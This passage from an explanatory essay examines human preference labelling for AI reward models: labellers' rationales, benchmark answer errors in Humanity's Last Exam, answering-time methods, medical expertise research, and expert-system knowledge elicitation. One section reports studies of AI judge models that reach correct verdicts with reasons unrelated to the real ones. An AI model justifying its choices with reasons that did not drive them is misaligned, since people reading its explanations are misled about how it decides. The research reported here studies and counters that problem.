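Labellers soon learn that they will be asked for reasons, and may then pick the answer that is easier to defend. Asking for reasons on a random fifth of pairs would weaken this incentive. Explaining one choice may also affect how people judge the next pair. Melcher and Schooler mention research by Dodson, Johnson and Schooler in which describing one face made people worse at recognising faces they had not described. A project could avoid this by collecting a block of labels first and the reasons afterwards, but labellers would then have to reread the answers or explain their choices from memory.

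Locking the first label also prevents people from correcting it after more thought. The student may not notice the missing brain scan until halfway through writing the rationale. It is better to let people revise the label after writing and to keep both versions.

Pairs with known answers can then show whether the revisions help. Suppose a group changes 20 labels out of 100, 14 from wrong to right and 6 from right to wrong, which raises its accuracy by eight points. If each change were equally likely to be right or wrong, a split at least this uneven in either direction would still happen about 12% of the time, so the project would need more pairs to be confident. It should test specialists and students separately, since an average could hide a gain for one group and a loss for the other.

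Revisions could still come from the writing, the extra time, or both. To separate the two effects, the project could randomly assign half the labellers to look at the pair for the same number of minutes without writing. If they improve as much as the writers, the extra time explains the improvement.

### Quick reviews of Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of very hard academic questions for AI models. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Scale AI, a data company, built it with nearly 1,000 contributors. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version published in *Nature*, describes how they chose the questions. Contributors had to supply an answer and a detailed solution with each question. If leading AI models couldn't answer it, it went to reviewers with graduate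 degrees in the field. About 13,000 questions reached this stage, and each received one to three reviews in the first round. Organisers and reviewers then approved the final set, which contains 2,500 public questions.

According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the exam's reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy.

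FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, later audited the text-only chemistry and biology questions with a team of experts. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* reports that the audit found published research directly contradicting 29% (± 3.7 points) of the answers. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson. Scientists have made only a handful of atoms of this element, which decay within milliseconds, and it may not be a gas. Scale AI then found an error rate of 18% in its own check. Even 18% is high for a test in which every question was supposed to have a single correct answer.

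Haste was probably not the only cause. FutureHouse blamed the incentive to write questions that AI models would fail. The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, and a model can fail a question because the official answer is wrong.

Suppose contributors write 1,000 questions, of which 50 have wrong official answers. The AI models correctly answer 85% of the 950 sound questions, and the filter removes these, leaving about 142. The models never give the wrong official answers, so all 50 faulty questions remain. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 26% before any reviewer sees them. These numbers are illustrative, but the same thing can happen whenever a feedback project selects the pairs on which a model disagrees with its labellers. Such a project will collect many of the labellers' mistakes along with the difficult pairs, so it should allow more time for checking the pairs it selects.

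Adding reviewers is not always a substitute for giving them more time, because three people who trust the same plausible solution will all miss its error. The project would then do better to pay one of them to look up the answer.

FutureHouse released a smaller set of chemistry and biology questions that people and AI tools had checked. HLE-Diamond, a newer version of the whole test, has 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now includes HLE-Diamond in an overall index of AI models and lists the original test as a legacy evaluation.

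### Learning from answering time

A project can also use the time people take to estimate how strong their preferences are. Faster choices often indicate stronger preferences, because people tend to hesitate when two options seem close. An ordinary label doesn't record preference strength, and *ResponseRank* presents a way to recover some of that information.

Comparing raw times across labellers would be misleading. The physician might take 15 seconds on the seizure answers and 40 seconds on a pair about depression, while the student takes 10 and 20 minutes. Judged on the same time scale, both of the physician's preferences would seem stronger than both of the student's. ResponseRank compares times only within a group where they mean roughly the same thing, such as one person's labels. It also uses only the order of the times, so it ranks each person's preference on the seizure pair as the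 stronger one without assuming how much stronger.

The reward model then learns from that ranking. Let *s*₁ be its score gap between the chosen and rejected answers on the faster comparison, and *s*₂ the gap on the slower one. The method gives the observed order this probability:

$$P = \frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}+1} \times \frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_2}+1}$$

The 1 in each denominator represents an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero that is always ranked last. This pushes both gaps to be positive, so the model learns both which answer won and how strongly. If the gaps are 2 for the faster choice and 1 for the slower one, the probability is 0.49. Swapping the gaps lowers it to 0.22. Training therefore favours a larger gap for the faster choice. With one comparison in the group, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry.

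In tests with simulated answering times, ResponseRank matched the standard method's accuracy with 61% to 83% of the data. Shuffling the times made the results worse, which suggests the method was using information in them. But the simulation assumed the link between answering speed and strength of preference that the method depends on.

Answering time did not help on real labels from MultiPref. Labellers in that project also had to rate the strength of their preference, judge separate qualities and write justifications, and this extra work may have hidden any useful pattern in their answering times. Ranking comparisons by how much the four labellers agreed worked better. It raised the reward model's score on a separate test, RewardBench 2, by 3.0 percentage points over the standard method, and matched the standard method's final score with about 30% fewer pairs. Labellers' own ratings of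 preference strength added only 0.6 points, which could easily have been chance.

A project that uses answering time should record when the person clicks, before asking for reasons. It should compare times only between pairs of similar length, since longer answers take longer to read even when the choice is clear. Even then, a quick choice can reflect false confidence. A student who believes that every first seizure calls for a lumbar puncture may choose the wrong answer in seconds, and ResponseRank would train the reward model to prefer that answer more strongly. Before giving fast labels more weight, the project should check on pairs with known answers that each group's fast labels are more accurate than its slow ones.

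## Asking labellers for their reasons

A project that wants reasons as well as labels has to decide which labellers to ask for them. The most detailed explanation may contain mistakes, and even a correct one may not be the labeller's actual reason for choosing an answer. Explanations also don't always improve reward models.

### What experts leave out

In a cricothyrotomy, a doctor cuts through the front of the neck to open an emergency airway. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) examines how much experts omit when they teach this operation. Researchers at the University of Southern California filmed three experts giving a lesson and later interviewed them using *cognitive task analysis*, a structured way of questioning people about how they do a task. The researchers also drew up a reference list of 46 steps with the help of three more surgeons.

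In the lessons, the experts left out an average of 71% of the 14 items of clinical knowledge, 51% of the 27 actions and 73% of the 5 decisions. They explained how to carry out an action only 13% of the time. In the interviews, each expert first described the operation without help and covered 44% of the 46 steps. Prompting raised this to 66%, which still left about 15 steps unmentioned.

These figures may exaggerate the problem. The researchers worked from transcripts, so a surgeon who pointed to the right spot without naming it would seem to have left it out. Some omissions may also have been differences in technique. But a labeller who types a rationale can't point at anything, so the same habits could do more harm in labelling. The study included no students, so it can't show whether intermediates omit less.

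People who write about training often claim that experts omit about 70% of their decisions. *Using cognitive task analysis to capture expert knowledge and skills* (Yates, Feldon and Clark, 2011), a description of a conference workshop, gives this figure without a source. Learnlets' *experts and explanations* (2022) repeats the figure and credits the Southern California group, but changes the claim to say that experts can't access about 70% of what they do. The group was interested in the subject before the workshop. *Instructional implications of cognitive task analysis* (Feldon and Clark, 2006) discusses the accuracy of experts' self-reports, and Clark also worked with Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues on *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, which they submitted to a journal in 2007.

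The original source of the 70% figure is unclear. The airway study found a similar rate, but it appeared three years after the workshop. With three experts and five decisions, it also had only 15 opportunities for an expert to omit a decision, and the experts omitted about 11. Even if those 15 were independent, the true omission rate could be anywhere from about half to nine-tenths. So 70% is plausible for some surgical lessons, but it is a poor basis for predicting what a physician will leave out when comparing two AI answers.

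The improvement from prompting is more useful to a feedback project. Getting general rules out of an expert takes long interviews, but a labelling form can at least include specific questions instead of an empty comment box, such as which fact decided the choice and what change to the losing answer would have reversed it.

### The intermediate effect

The intermediate effect, described earlier, suggests that students leave out less than specialists, even though they know less. Schmidt and Boshuizen (1993), in *On the origin of intermediate effects in clinical case recall*, ran two experiments to explain this effect.

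The first experiment had 120 participants: 24 internists, 24 medical students from each of the second, fourth and sixth years, and 24 first-year students of other health subjects, who served as laypeople. Everyone read a 270-word description of a young man with a high fever. The full diagnosis was an acute bacterial infection of a heart valve, caused by contaminated needles. Each participant had either three and a half minutes, 75 seconds or 30 seconds to read. They then turned the page, wrote down everything they could remember, gave a diagnosis and explained what was happening in the patient's body.

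With three and a half minutes to read, all three groups of medical students remembered more than either the laypeople or the internists, so a graph of recall against training looks like an upside-down U. The pattern was weaker with 75 seconds and disappeared with 30 seconds, when the sixth-year students and internists remembered the most. Less reading time sharply reduced how much the students remembered but had no clear effect on the internists.

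Schmidt and Boshuizen attribute this to *knowledge encapsulation*, in which experts pack detailed knowledge into a few higher-level concepts. A student considers the fever, chills, sweating and fast pulse separately and tries to connect them, which takes time but leaves many details in memory. An internist who has seen many such patients recognises a "septic condition", a phrase that covered 26 of the 71 pieces of information in the text. The internists used about five times as many such summaries as the sixth-year students.

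Labellers can reread the answers, so their memory matters less than their explanations. In this experiment the explanations followed the same upside-down U. One fourth-year student made 42 points and tried to account for almost every symptom, while an internist with 11 years of experience made 10. But the student wrongly blamed bacteria from a cat bite. The internists' short explanations contained more of the 11 concepts that Schmidt and Boshuizen, with help from two internists, had identified as enough to explain the whole case.

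The second experiment showed that the experts still had detailed knowledge. A hundred participants first said everything they knew about this kind of infection, for either 30 seconds or three and a half minutes. They then had 30 seconds to read the case. Medical students remembered more of the case if they had talked for longer, but internists didn't, so the intermediate effect returned despite the short reading time. But the internists had given more information than the students while talking. An expert may therefore write only a two-line rationale because the task didn't seem to require more.

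Later research supports this. *A failure to reproduce the intermediate effect in clinical case recall* (Van de Wiel, Schmidt and Boshuizen, 1998) repeated most of the first experiment with four cases, and this time recall rose steadily with expertise. The internists wrote much more than in the earlier study, and less time reduced their recall as much as everyone else's. Van de Wiel and colleagues couldn't explain the difference, but concluded that experts can easily switch between condensed and detailed representations of a case.

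Instructions seem to be one way to make them switch. In *Inducing Expertise Shifts in Clinical Case Recall through the Manipulation of Processing*, Wimmers, Schmidt and colleagues (2005) gave laboratory results to kidney specialists, students and novices. Asking participants to elaborate on each result increased the specialists' recall but made no difference to the other groups. When participants saw the results with the patient's history and examination, and were not asked to elaborate, the intermediate effect reappeared.

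Other researchers have found the effect outside general medicine. In Eberhard, Klomp and colleagues' *The intermediate effect and the diagnostic accuracy in clinical case recall* (2009), fifth-year dental students wrote down more than the 20 specialist dentists did. Gobet and Borg (2011), in *The intermediate effect in clinical case recall is present in musculoskeletal physiotherapy*, found the same upside-down U among 40 participants. (The previous section covers Gobet's criticism of the Dreyfus model.) So the effect is real, but it depends on the task and instructions.

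In the 1993 and 1998 studies, in dentistry and physiotherapy, diagnoses improved with expertise whether or not the experts remembered the most. A manager who rewarded labellers for longer rationales could therefore favour people with worse judgement.

A long rationale from an expert may be a sign that the pair being compared is unfamiliar to them. Schmidt and Boshuizen mention research by Patel, Groen and Arocha in which medical experts gave longer and more detailed explanations for cases outside their own specialty. If a physician who usually writes two lines writes ten, the label may deserve a second opinion.

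### Are these the real reasons?

A rationale can be medically correct but wrong about how the labeller decided. The physician might have preferred A because it was better laid out, and noticed the missing scan only when asked for a reason. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often misreport what caused their judgements. In Wilson's later jam study, giving reasons seemed to change the judgement itself.

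The order in which labellers read two answers may affect their choice, but few would give it as a reason. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin et al., 2025) describes an NVIDIA dataset in which labellers compared two AI answers and justified each choice. They preferred the second answer in 41.6% of cases and the first in 36.5%. Stronger models may have written more of the second answers, but the paper also suggests that the answer people read last may have made a stronger impression.

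K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied to Nisbett and Wilson that people report their thoughts more reliably when they think aloud while solving a problem than when they reconstruct those thoughts afterwards.

This defence probably helps the student, who can say each step aloud, more than a physician who just recognises the better answer. The student's account may then be more truthful than the physician's, even when it contains a medical mistake, because the student really did mark A down for leaving out a lumbar puncture.

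Schmidt and Boshuizen's first experiment provides some indirect evidence. All participants could take as long as they liked to write their explanations, but most students who had less time to read the case wrote less. The length of the internists' explanations hardly changed with reading time. Schmidt and Boshuizen take this to mean that the students' explanations reflected the knowledge they had used while reading. That is plausible, but students who had less time also remembered less of the case, so they had fewer symptoms to explain.

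Thinking aloud could influence the label, because it happens before the labeller has chosen. A project could use it on a small separate sample to learn how people decide, and collect the other labels without it.

The project can also check stated reasons by editing the answers. If the student says that B lost because it left out the scan, the project could add the scan to B and show the student the new pair a few weeks later, mixed in with many others. If the student still prefers A just as strongly, the scan probably wasn't the main reason. Edits that shouldn't matter, made to other pairs, would show how much people's preferences shift anyway. The project should ask how strong each preference is, because someone with several good reasons for preferring an answer may still prefer it after one of them is removed. Running the same test on specialists and students would show which group's reasons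 better predict their choices, which matters more than how convincing the reasons sound.

### Teaching a model to explain its verdict

HelpSteer2-Preference included an early test of whether human reasons improve a reward model. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained a language model to read two answers, write a justification like the labellers' and then name the better answer. They trained another copy to name the better answer without a justification. These are their accuracy scores on RewardBench, a collection of comparisons with preset answers:

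| Part of the test | Trained on verdicts only | Trained on justifications and verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Easier conversations | 96.1 | 94.4 |
| Harder conversations | 80.0 | 82.2 |
| Safety | 93.1 | 90.9 |
| Mathematics and code | 90.9 | 84.9 |
| Overall | 90.0 | 88.1 |

Overall, the justifications made the model worse. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues suggest that a model learns why one answer is better more effectively on its own than from people's explanations. Their best model, which scored each answer without writing an explanation, reached 94.1, but it also learned from separate ratings of each answer.

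The results by category are more encouraging, as justifications helped with the harder conversations, which most closely matched the purpose of the training data. They lowered scores most in mathematics and code. Using up to three people's justifications for each pair instead of one person's raised the overall score from 86.1 to 88.1. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues warn that they had only about 6,600 general comparisons with free-form justifications, and that other data might lead to a different conclusion.

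The training method may have been part of the problem. The model learned to predict the labellers' exact words, so it could be penalized for giving the same reason in different words. Also, most of the labellers' words explained the verdict, and only a few stated it.

### Rewarding a model for finding the same reasons

In 2026, two teams at the Chinese technology company Alibaba tried a method in which a model writes its reasons in its own words and gives a verdict. Another model then checks whether the reasons match those a person gave. Both teams took the human reasons from HelpSteer3, NVIDIA's later and larger dataset.

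Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) were worried about models that reach the right verdict for bad reasons. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, they give an example in which a user asked for advertisements of at most 100 characters for a game called Tips. People preferred the second of two answers, mainly because the first exceeded the limit and never named the game. OpenAI's o3-mini also chose the second, but praised its emoji and its heading, which said the advertisements were under 100 characters. It gave none of the four reasons that people gave, while the larger o3 model gave three.

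Wang, Liu and colleagues used GPT-5 to split each person's explanation into separate reasons. During training, a model received no reward for a wrong verdict. For a right verdict, its reward was

$$R = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{k} \frac{m_k}{k}$$

where *H* is the number of human reasons. The sum covers each position *k* in the model's list that holds a matching reason, and *m*ₖ is the number of matches up to that point. If a person gave four reasons and the model matched two of them in first and third place, the reward would be (1/1 + 2/3)/4, or about 0.42. Moving the second match from third to second place would raise it to 0.5, so the formula encourages a model to put the most important reasons first.

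Compared with training on verdicts alone, this method raised a smaller model's average score on two difficult tests from 76.8% to 82.9% and a larger model's from 80.3% to 84.6%. Rewarding only the reasons failed, because the model then gave verdicts that didn't follow from its reasoning. When Wang, Liu and colleagues used the larger models to train a chatbot, the version with human reasons raised the chatbot's creative-writing score from 62.0% to 69.1%. The gain on other hard prompts was only about two points, within the margin of error.

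Training on verdicts alone also made the models' reasons worse. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. When the reward included human reasons, the share fell to almost zero. This is a good argument for collecting reasons if people will read the model's explanations.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler rule. The model earned one point for a right verdict, plus a bonus if its main points were similar enough to the person's. This raised average accuracy on seven tests from 61.6% to 64.8%.

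They also found that giving the bonus on pairs with human explanations and training on bare verdicts for the rest worked worse than using bare verdicts throughout. This is a problem for projects that ask for reasons on only some pairs, such as the random fifth suggested earlier. They solved it by training another model to predict the bonus where no human explanation existed, and by continuing to update that model during training. On similar data, this did about as well as having human explanations for every pair.

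### When the human reasons are wrong or incomplete

Neither reward rule checks whether the labeller's reasons are correct. Suppose the student's two reasons about the seizure answers are that B leaves out the scan and that A leaves out a lumbar puncture. Under Wang, Liu and colleagues' formula, a model that chooses A earns 0.5 if it mentions only the scan, and 1 if it also repeats the mistake about the lumbar puncture.

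If the physician mentions only the scan, a model that lists the scan first scores 1, whatever other reasons it adds. So under this formula an expert's omission can do less harm than an intermediate's mistake, although the model learns nothing about the reasons the expert left out.

The other team's rule is less forgiving of omissions. It measures similarity with an *F1 score*, which combines the share of the model's points that match with the share of the person's points that the model found. If the model mentions the scan and two other sound points, one of its three points matches the physician's and it has found everything the physician wrote. The score is then 2 × (1/3 × 1)/(1/3 + 1) = 0.5, and the bonus requires more than 0.5. The model would lose its bonus for knowing more than the physician wrote down. (In practice, the method first tries to remove minor points, which may help.)

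A project could reduce both problems by having a specialist check a student's reasons, which should take less time than writing a full rationale. The specialist could delete the lumbar puncture and add anything important that the student missed.

Combining several people's reasons would also help to catch what one person leaves out. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025), people marked the words that justified a label for hateful text. Using every word that anyone had marked was better than relying on one annotator, who might mark too few. *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2026) observes, from a small group of annotators, that people can also have different reasons for the same label. But combining reasons also keeps everyone's mistakes, so it works best when someone checks the combined reasons.

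### Reasons or more labels?

Some of the recent gains may not require human reasons. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also rewarded models for giving the right reasons, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference reasons or merged them from several people's comments. The paper's 14-billion-parameter model gave unsound reasons for 29% of its correct verdicts on HelpSteer3, compared with 47% after training on verdicts alone. Its accuracy rose only from 75.5% to 76.3%.

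Gemini 3 Pro also judged whether the reasons were sound, and it got the best score of all the models tested. This could partly be because the standard came from its own reasoning. Lai and colleagues checked its judgements against people's, but agreement with Gemini is still weaker evidence than agreement with independent specialists.

A comparison of two judge models gives a stronger argument for caring about reasons. The judges had almost the same accuracy on standard tests, but one gave unsound reasons much more often. When each judge was used to train a chatbot, the chatbot trained by the judge with better reasons kept improving, while the other got much worse. However, the comparison covered only one pair of judges, which may have differed in other ways.

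Money spent on reasons could instead buy more labels. In *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability*, Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained models to read pathology reports and identify where a cancer began. Specialists had highlighted the words that supported the diagnosis, usually about 14 words in a report of nearly 600. Adding 96,679 of these highlights to the training data raised the simpler model's accuracy from 88.5% to 88.8%. Adding the same number of labelled reports instead raised it to 90.3%. A more advanced model's accuracy rose from 90.0% to 90.4% with the highlights and to 90.8% with the extra reports.

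Metzner and colleagues recommend labelling more reports if accuracy is the goal. But their comparison matched the number of items, not the hours of work. A specialist who has just read a report can highlight a phrase in seconds, but has to read another report before labelling it. Also, the models only sorted documents, and the highlights added no reasoning to the original text. The result is a good reason to compare costs before buying rationales, but it doesn't settle what would happen with a reward model.

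### Does it matter who writes them?

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have trained one reward model on top experts' reasons and an otherwise identical one on intermediates' reasons. Studies usually compare feedback that includes reasons with feedback that doesn't. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this comparison for a system that learns how to act, and *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) lets people attach several safety reasons to one preference.

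The closest evidence on skill comes from online crowdwork. In *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, Chiang and Lee (2022) had workers mark the words that supported a label. They found that quality depended heavily on the workers' qualifications, and that the instructions affected what people marked. Crowdworkers' explanations can be poor even when their labels are usable. *REV* (2022) describes many of the explanations in one well-known dataset as noisy or uninformative. These results are a reason to avoid unscreened novices, but they don't help much in choosing between the student and the physician.

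The Alibaba results are mildly encouraging for intermediates. Wang, Zeng and colleagues recruited more than 6,400 people for HelpSteer3, and nearly half of the comparisons were general ones, for which they didn't set the entry requirements that specialists had to meet. Few of these people can have been among the best in their fields, yet their reasons improved the reward models. They could search the internet to check facts but weren't allowed to use AI tools. Other projects should probably ban AI tools too, since a rationale pasted from a chatbot doesn't show the labeller's own judgement.

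The comparison of specialists' and students' labels proposed earlier could be adapted to test this. Every reward model would get the same labels but different reasons, and one would get no reasons. The project should also include a version in which specialists answer specific questions instead of filling in an empty box. The research on medical recall suggests that experts have much more to say than they usually write down, so without specific questions, researchers could mistake short answers for a lack of useful reasons.

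## Turning expert knowledge into rules and rubrics

A rationale explains one choice, but a rubric must work on answers its author has never seen, so the author has to state general rules. People who built *expert systems* faced the same problem from the 1970s onwards. These programs applied specialised knowledge to a narrow task, such as diagnosing an infection or checking an order for a computer. Much of that knowledge came from interviews with people who did the task well. A few researchers also tested how well people's stated rules matched the judgements those people made.

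### From an interview to a rule

*The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 1977) described the *knowledge engineer*, who applied AI research to difficult problems that required experts' knowledge. The engineer usually knew little about the problem's field and began by interviewing an expert in it.

Shadbolt's *Eliciting Expertise* includes part of an engineer's interview with a geologist. Asked what he would do with a rock sample, the geologist said he would look at the size of its grains. When the engineer asked why, the geologist explained that coarse crystals show that the rock cooled slowly, deep underground, which makes it "plutonic". The engineer could then write a rule: if the grain size is large, then the rock is plutonic.

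Shadbolt recommends a fixed list of questions, each with its own purpose. A project could use the list to write a rubric for the seizure question. The replies below are illustrative.

| Question | Purpose | What a physician might say about a lumbar puncture |
|---|---|---|
| Why would you do that? | Turns a statement into a rule | To look for an infection around the brain |
| Is that always the case? | Finds the limits of the rule | No, only if there is a fever or another sign of infection |
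| What if the patient did have a fever? | Produces a rule for the opposite condition | Then leaving it out could be a serious fault |
| Can you tell me about an unusual case? | Brings in exceptions | Someone with a weak immune system may have an infection without a fever |

The questions reveal only the limits that the person knows about. A student who believes that every first seizure needs a lumbar puncture will confidently answer yes to the second question.

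Engineers also had to test the rules they wrote down. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, recommend watching an expert solve several problems, writing a rough procedure, and then having the engineer follow it on a test case while the expert looks on. The expert will quickly notice missing or mistaken steps. After several rounds, other experts solve some of the same problems, which shows whether the first expert's habits are unusual.

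Xerox used this approach for Pride, a system that helped engineers design the path paper takes through a copier. Before anyone wrote any code, the team had a document of more than 20 closely typed pages, with over 100 pages of appendices. The experts corrected it, and then the knowledge engineers tried to solve new design problems by following it exactly. This revealed knowledge the experts had been using without stating.

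### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

Builders called this stage a bottleneck because it was slow, took up scarce experts' time and delayed everything that depended on it. R1, one of the most successful expert systems, shows how much could be missing from a first version. The Digital Equipment Corporation used it to check that customers' computer orders included all the right parts. The first prototype, which the company tested in 1980, had about 750 rules. After more than 50 person-years of further work, the system had about 3,500.

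Bobrow and colleagues break down 2,500 of the added rules. Just under 40% made major refinements to the system's knowledge, and another 10% made minor ones. So about 1,200 rules improved what the system already did, well over the number in the whole prototype. The rest dealt with other types of computer and extra tasks such as laying out cables. The company almost cancelled R1 three times, partly because the word "expert" had led people to expect a system that didn't make mistakes.

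A common explanation for the bottleneck is that people find it harder to state what they know as they become more skilled. This idea, called the *paradox of expertise*, is credited to Paul Johnson in 1983. Doyle (1984), in *Expert Systems Without Computers*, quotes an earlier remark by Feigenbaum that an expert "knows more than he is aware of knowing".

Shadbolt distinguishes knowledge that begins as explicit rules and becomes automatic with practice, as in the Dreyfus model, from knowledge that may never have been in words, such as how to recognise a visual pattern. Prompting an expert in an interview may recover forgotten rules, but it can't recover rules that were never put into words. Shadbolt adds that experts often give spurious justifications for good decisions, so the rules they state, like their rationales, can differ from how they actually decide.

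D'Agapeyeff, in *The nature of expertise and its elicitation for business expert systems*, disagreed that experts were inarticulate and found it a mystery where the idea had come from. His company sold software for building expert systems, and he drew on experience with about 2,000 sets of rules. He thought a confident, comfortable and properly prompted expert would exhaust any knowledge engineer. In one informal experiment, 18 general practitioners spent a weekend writing down how they diagnosed four routine conditions. They agreed on draft rules, though these were far from complete.

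D'Agapeyeff admits that his evidence is mainly anecdotal, and he had software to sell. Many of his examples were business tasks, such as assessing loans to farmers, which people probably find easier to put into words than what they see in an X-ray. But he disagrees with the pessimists less than it seems, because he agrees that experts don't produce much without sustained prompting. He found that the best prompt was a program that had just made a mistake, because the expert could respond with a rule involving factors the engineer had never heard of.

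An expert may write many rules and still get them wrong, so someone has to check the rules against the expert's actual verdicts.

### Soybean diseases

*A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois* (Michalski, Davis and colleagues, 1983) describes two sets of rules for diagnosing 17 diseases. Both sets used features that a grower could easily report, such as the month, the rainfall and the condition of the leaves.

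For the first set, plant pathologists described how they made each diagnosis, and the researchers turned their descriptions into a scoring system much like a rubric. Important signs counted for 80% of the score and supporting signs for 20%. For powdery mildew, the important signs were an outbreak in August or September, abnormal leaves, and mildew on the upper surface of the leaf. The supporting signs were low rainfall and normal or higher temperatures. A plant with all three important signs and one of the two supporting signs scored 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. The same plant scored 0.79 for downy mildew, partly because that disease grows on the lower surface. Because the scores were within 0.2, the system would name powdery mildew first and offer downy mildew as an alternative.

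A computer program derived the second set of rules from a few hundred diagnoses that pathologists had made. The researchers then tested both sets on 340 cases.

| Result on 340 cases | Rules the pathologists stated | Rules learned from diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Right disease came first | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Right disease came first or was an alternative | 96.9% | 100% |
| No diagnosis | 2.1% | 0% |
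| Average number of alternatives | 2.90 | 2.64 |

The stated rules failed to put the right disease first in about 96 cases, compared with about 8 for the learned rules. But the stated rules rarely left the right disease out altogether. The pathologists seem to have known which signs mattered but had trouble weighing them against each other. Some of the weighting problem may not have been their fault, because the researchers had simply assumed the 80% and 20% weights. A rubric could fail in the same way, with sensible criteria but the wrong number of points for each.

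The comparison also favored the learned rules. Ben-David and Mandel (1995) point out in *Classification Accuracy* that the learning program already contained some expert knowledge, so the comparison wasn't purely between labels and explanations. The 97.6% would also mean less if the program had learned from any of the test cases.

The learned rules could also be odd. A plant could satisfy the rule for purple seed stain by having normal leaves and abnormal seeds of normal size, whether or not anything was purple. That may have been enough to distinguish the disease from the other 16, but it could easily go wrong on an eighteenth. A pathologist would have said "purple", and that rule would still make sense when a new disease appeared. So learned rules may fit familiar cases better but be less safe than stated rules on unfamiliar ones. This matters for AI training because a model may start producing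 answers unlike any that people have labelled.

### Students grading imaginary lecturers

Ben-David and Mandel ran their own experiment using learning methods with no expert knowledge built in. They asked business students to grade 100 imaginary lecturers. Each lecturer had ratings from 0 to 4 on four qualities: teaching important concepts, teaching method, ability to raise interest, and attitude towards students. The students then wrote if-then rules to explain how they had graded. They knew the rules were meant to match their own grades, and they could take as long as they liked.

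Most students finished the grading in under 20 minutes but needed over an hour for the rules. Of the 60 who heard the instructions, 39 did the grading and only 14 completed the rules to their own satisfaction.

For each of these 14 students, the researchers trained a small neural network on 70% of the grades and used it to predict the rest. They also tried OLM, a method that compares new lecturers with earlier examples, and regression, which fits a simple weighted formula. They measured the *mean squared error*, which squares each miss before averaging, so missing by two grades counts four times as much as missing by one.

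| Method of predicting a student's grades | Average error |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.319 |
| Regression | 0.533 |
| OLM | 0.551 |
| The student's own rules | 1.269 |

The neural network beat the written rules for all 14 students. (The published averages seem to divide the total for 14 students by 15, which makes each of them about 7% too low but doesn't affect the comparison.)

The rules did even worse than the table suggests. The grades had a standard deviation of 0.99, so always guessing the average grade would have given an error of about 0.98. The students' own rules had a larger error on average. One likely reason is that each student wrote only about 13 rules, while the four ratings could combine in 625 ways.

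Regression failed badly for one student, which raised its average error. Without that student, the average was 0.35, close to the neural network's 0.32. Most of these students were apparently using something like a weighted sum, but couldn't write it down as rules. Goldberg's study had also found that a simple formula could capture clinicians' judgements surprisingly well.

Ben-David and Mandel acknowledge that the task was simple and may not have needed expertise, that the lecturers were imaginary, and that the students weren't experienced decision-makers. They also treated the first version of the rules as final, whereas builders of real expert systems revised theirs repeatedly. A few rounds of correction would surely have helped.

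The experiment weakens the assumption that less skilled people are good at stating rules. The students had plenty of practice in rating lecturers and still couldn't describe what they did. A medical student who explains one case clearly may likewise struggle to write a rubric for a thousand cases. Because the participants were students, the experiment can't show that top experts are bad at stating rules.

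### Ways of asking

A better method of questioning might produce better rules. Burton, Shadbolt and colleagues (1990), in *The efficacy of knowledge elicitation techniques*, compared four methods in two fields that involve classifying things, with eight experts in each:

- a structured interview;
- *protocol analysis*, in which researchers record an expert solving a problem, often while thinking aloud, and analyse the transcript;
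- a card sort, in which the expert sorts cards into piles again and again, using a different distinction each time;
- a *laddered grid*, in which the expert and the interviewer build a diagram by asking for examples of each category, alternatives to them and the differences between them.

Protocol analysis was the least efficient of the four methods, though it is commonly used. It is a slow way to produce a long list of criteria, but it may still give a more truthful account of how someone decides.

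Shadbolt reports that card sorting and laddering produce as much knowledge as more natural methods, and sometimes more, even though experts tend to distrust these methods and feel they are doing badly when they use them. Because an expert's opinion of a method doesn't show how useful it is, the project shouldn't let the physician choose the method. *First generation expert systems* (1988), a review of the field, found that no method was best everywhere and recommended choosing one to suit the task and the people involved.

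Card sorting would work well for developing rubrics. A physician could sort 20 printed AI answers into piles, describe what distinguishes the piles, and then sort the answers again in a different way. The distinctions would become draft criteria, even if the physician could never have listed them unprompted.

The method can also affect the content of the rules. In one of Shadbolt's examples, a geologist sorted 18 rocks in seven ways and put dacite in the fine-grained pile. In another, a laddering interview produced a rule that a medium-grained rock of intermediate type may be dacite. The two examples may involve different geologists, but a project could easily collect two such conflicting rules without noticing. Dunite, lherzolite and peridotite also shared a pile in all seven sorts, so no rule based on those sorts could tell the three rocks apart.

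Burton and colleagues also put people who knew nothing about a field through the elicitation process, and they built plausible sets of rules using only common sense. This suggests that reading a rubric may not be enough to judge its quality. A novice could probably write that a medical answer should be accurate, recommend suitable tests and mention warning signs. That would sound reasonable but be almost no help in deciding whether a particular patient needs a scan.

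### Articulate experts and their apprentices

Doyle worried about a different bottleneck, the shortage of knowledge engineers. He thought much of their training went into coping with awkward programming tools, and that experts and beginners could do a lot of the work without a knowledge engineer or a computer.

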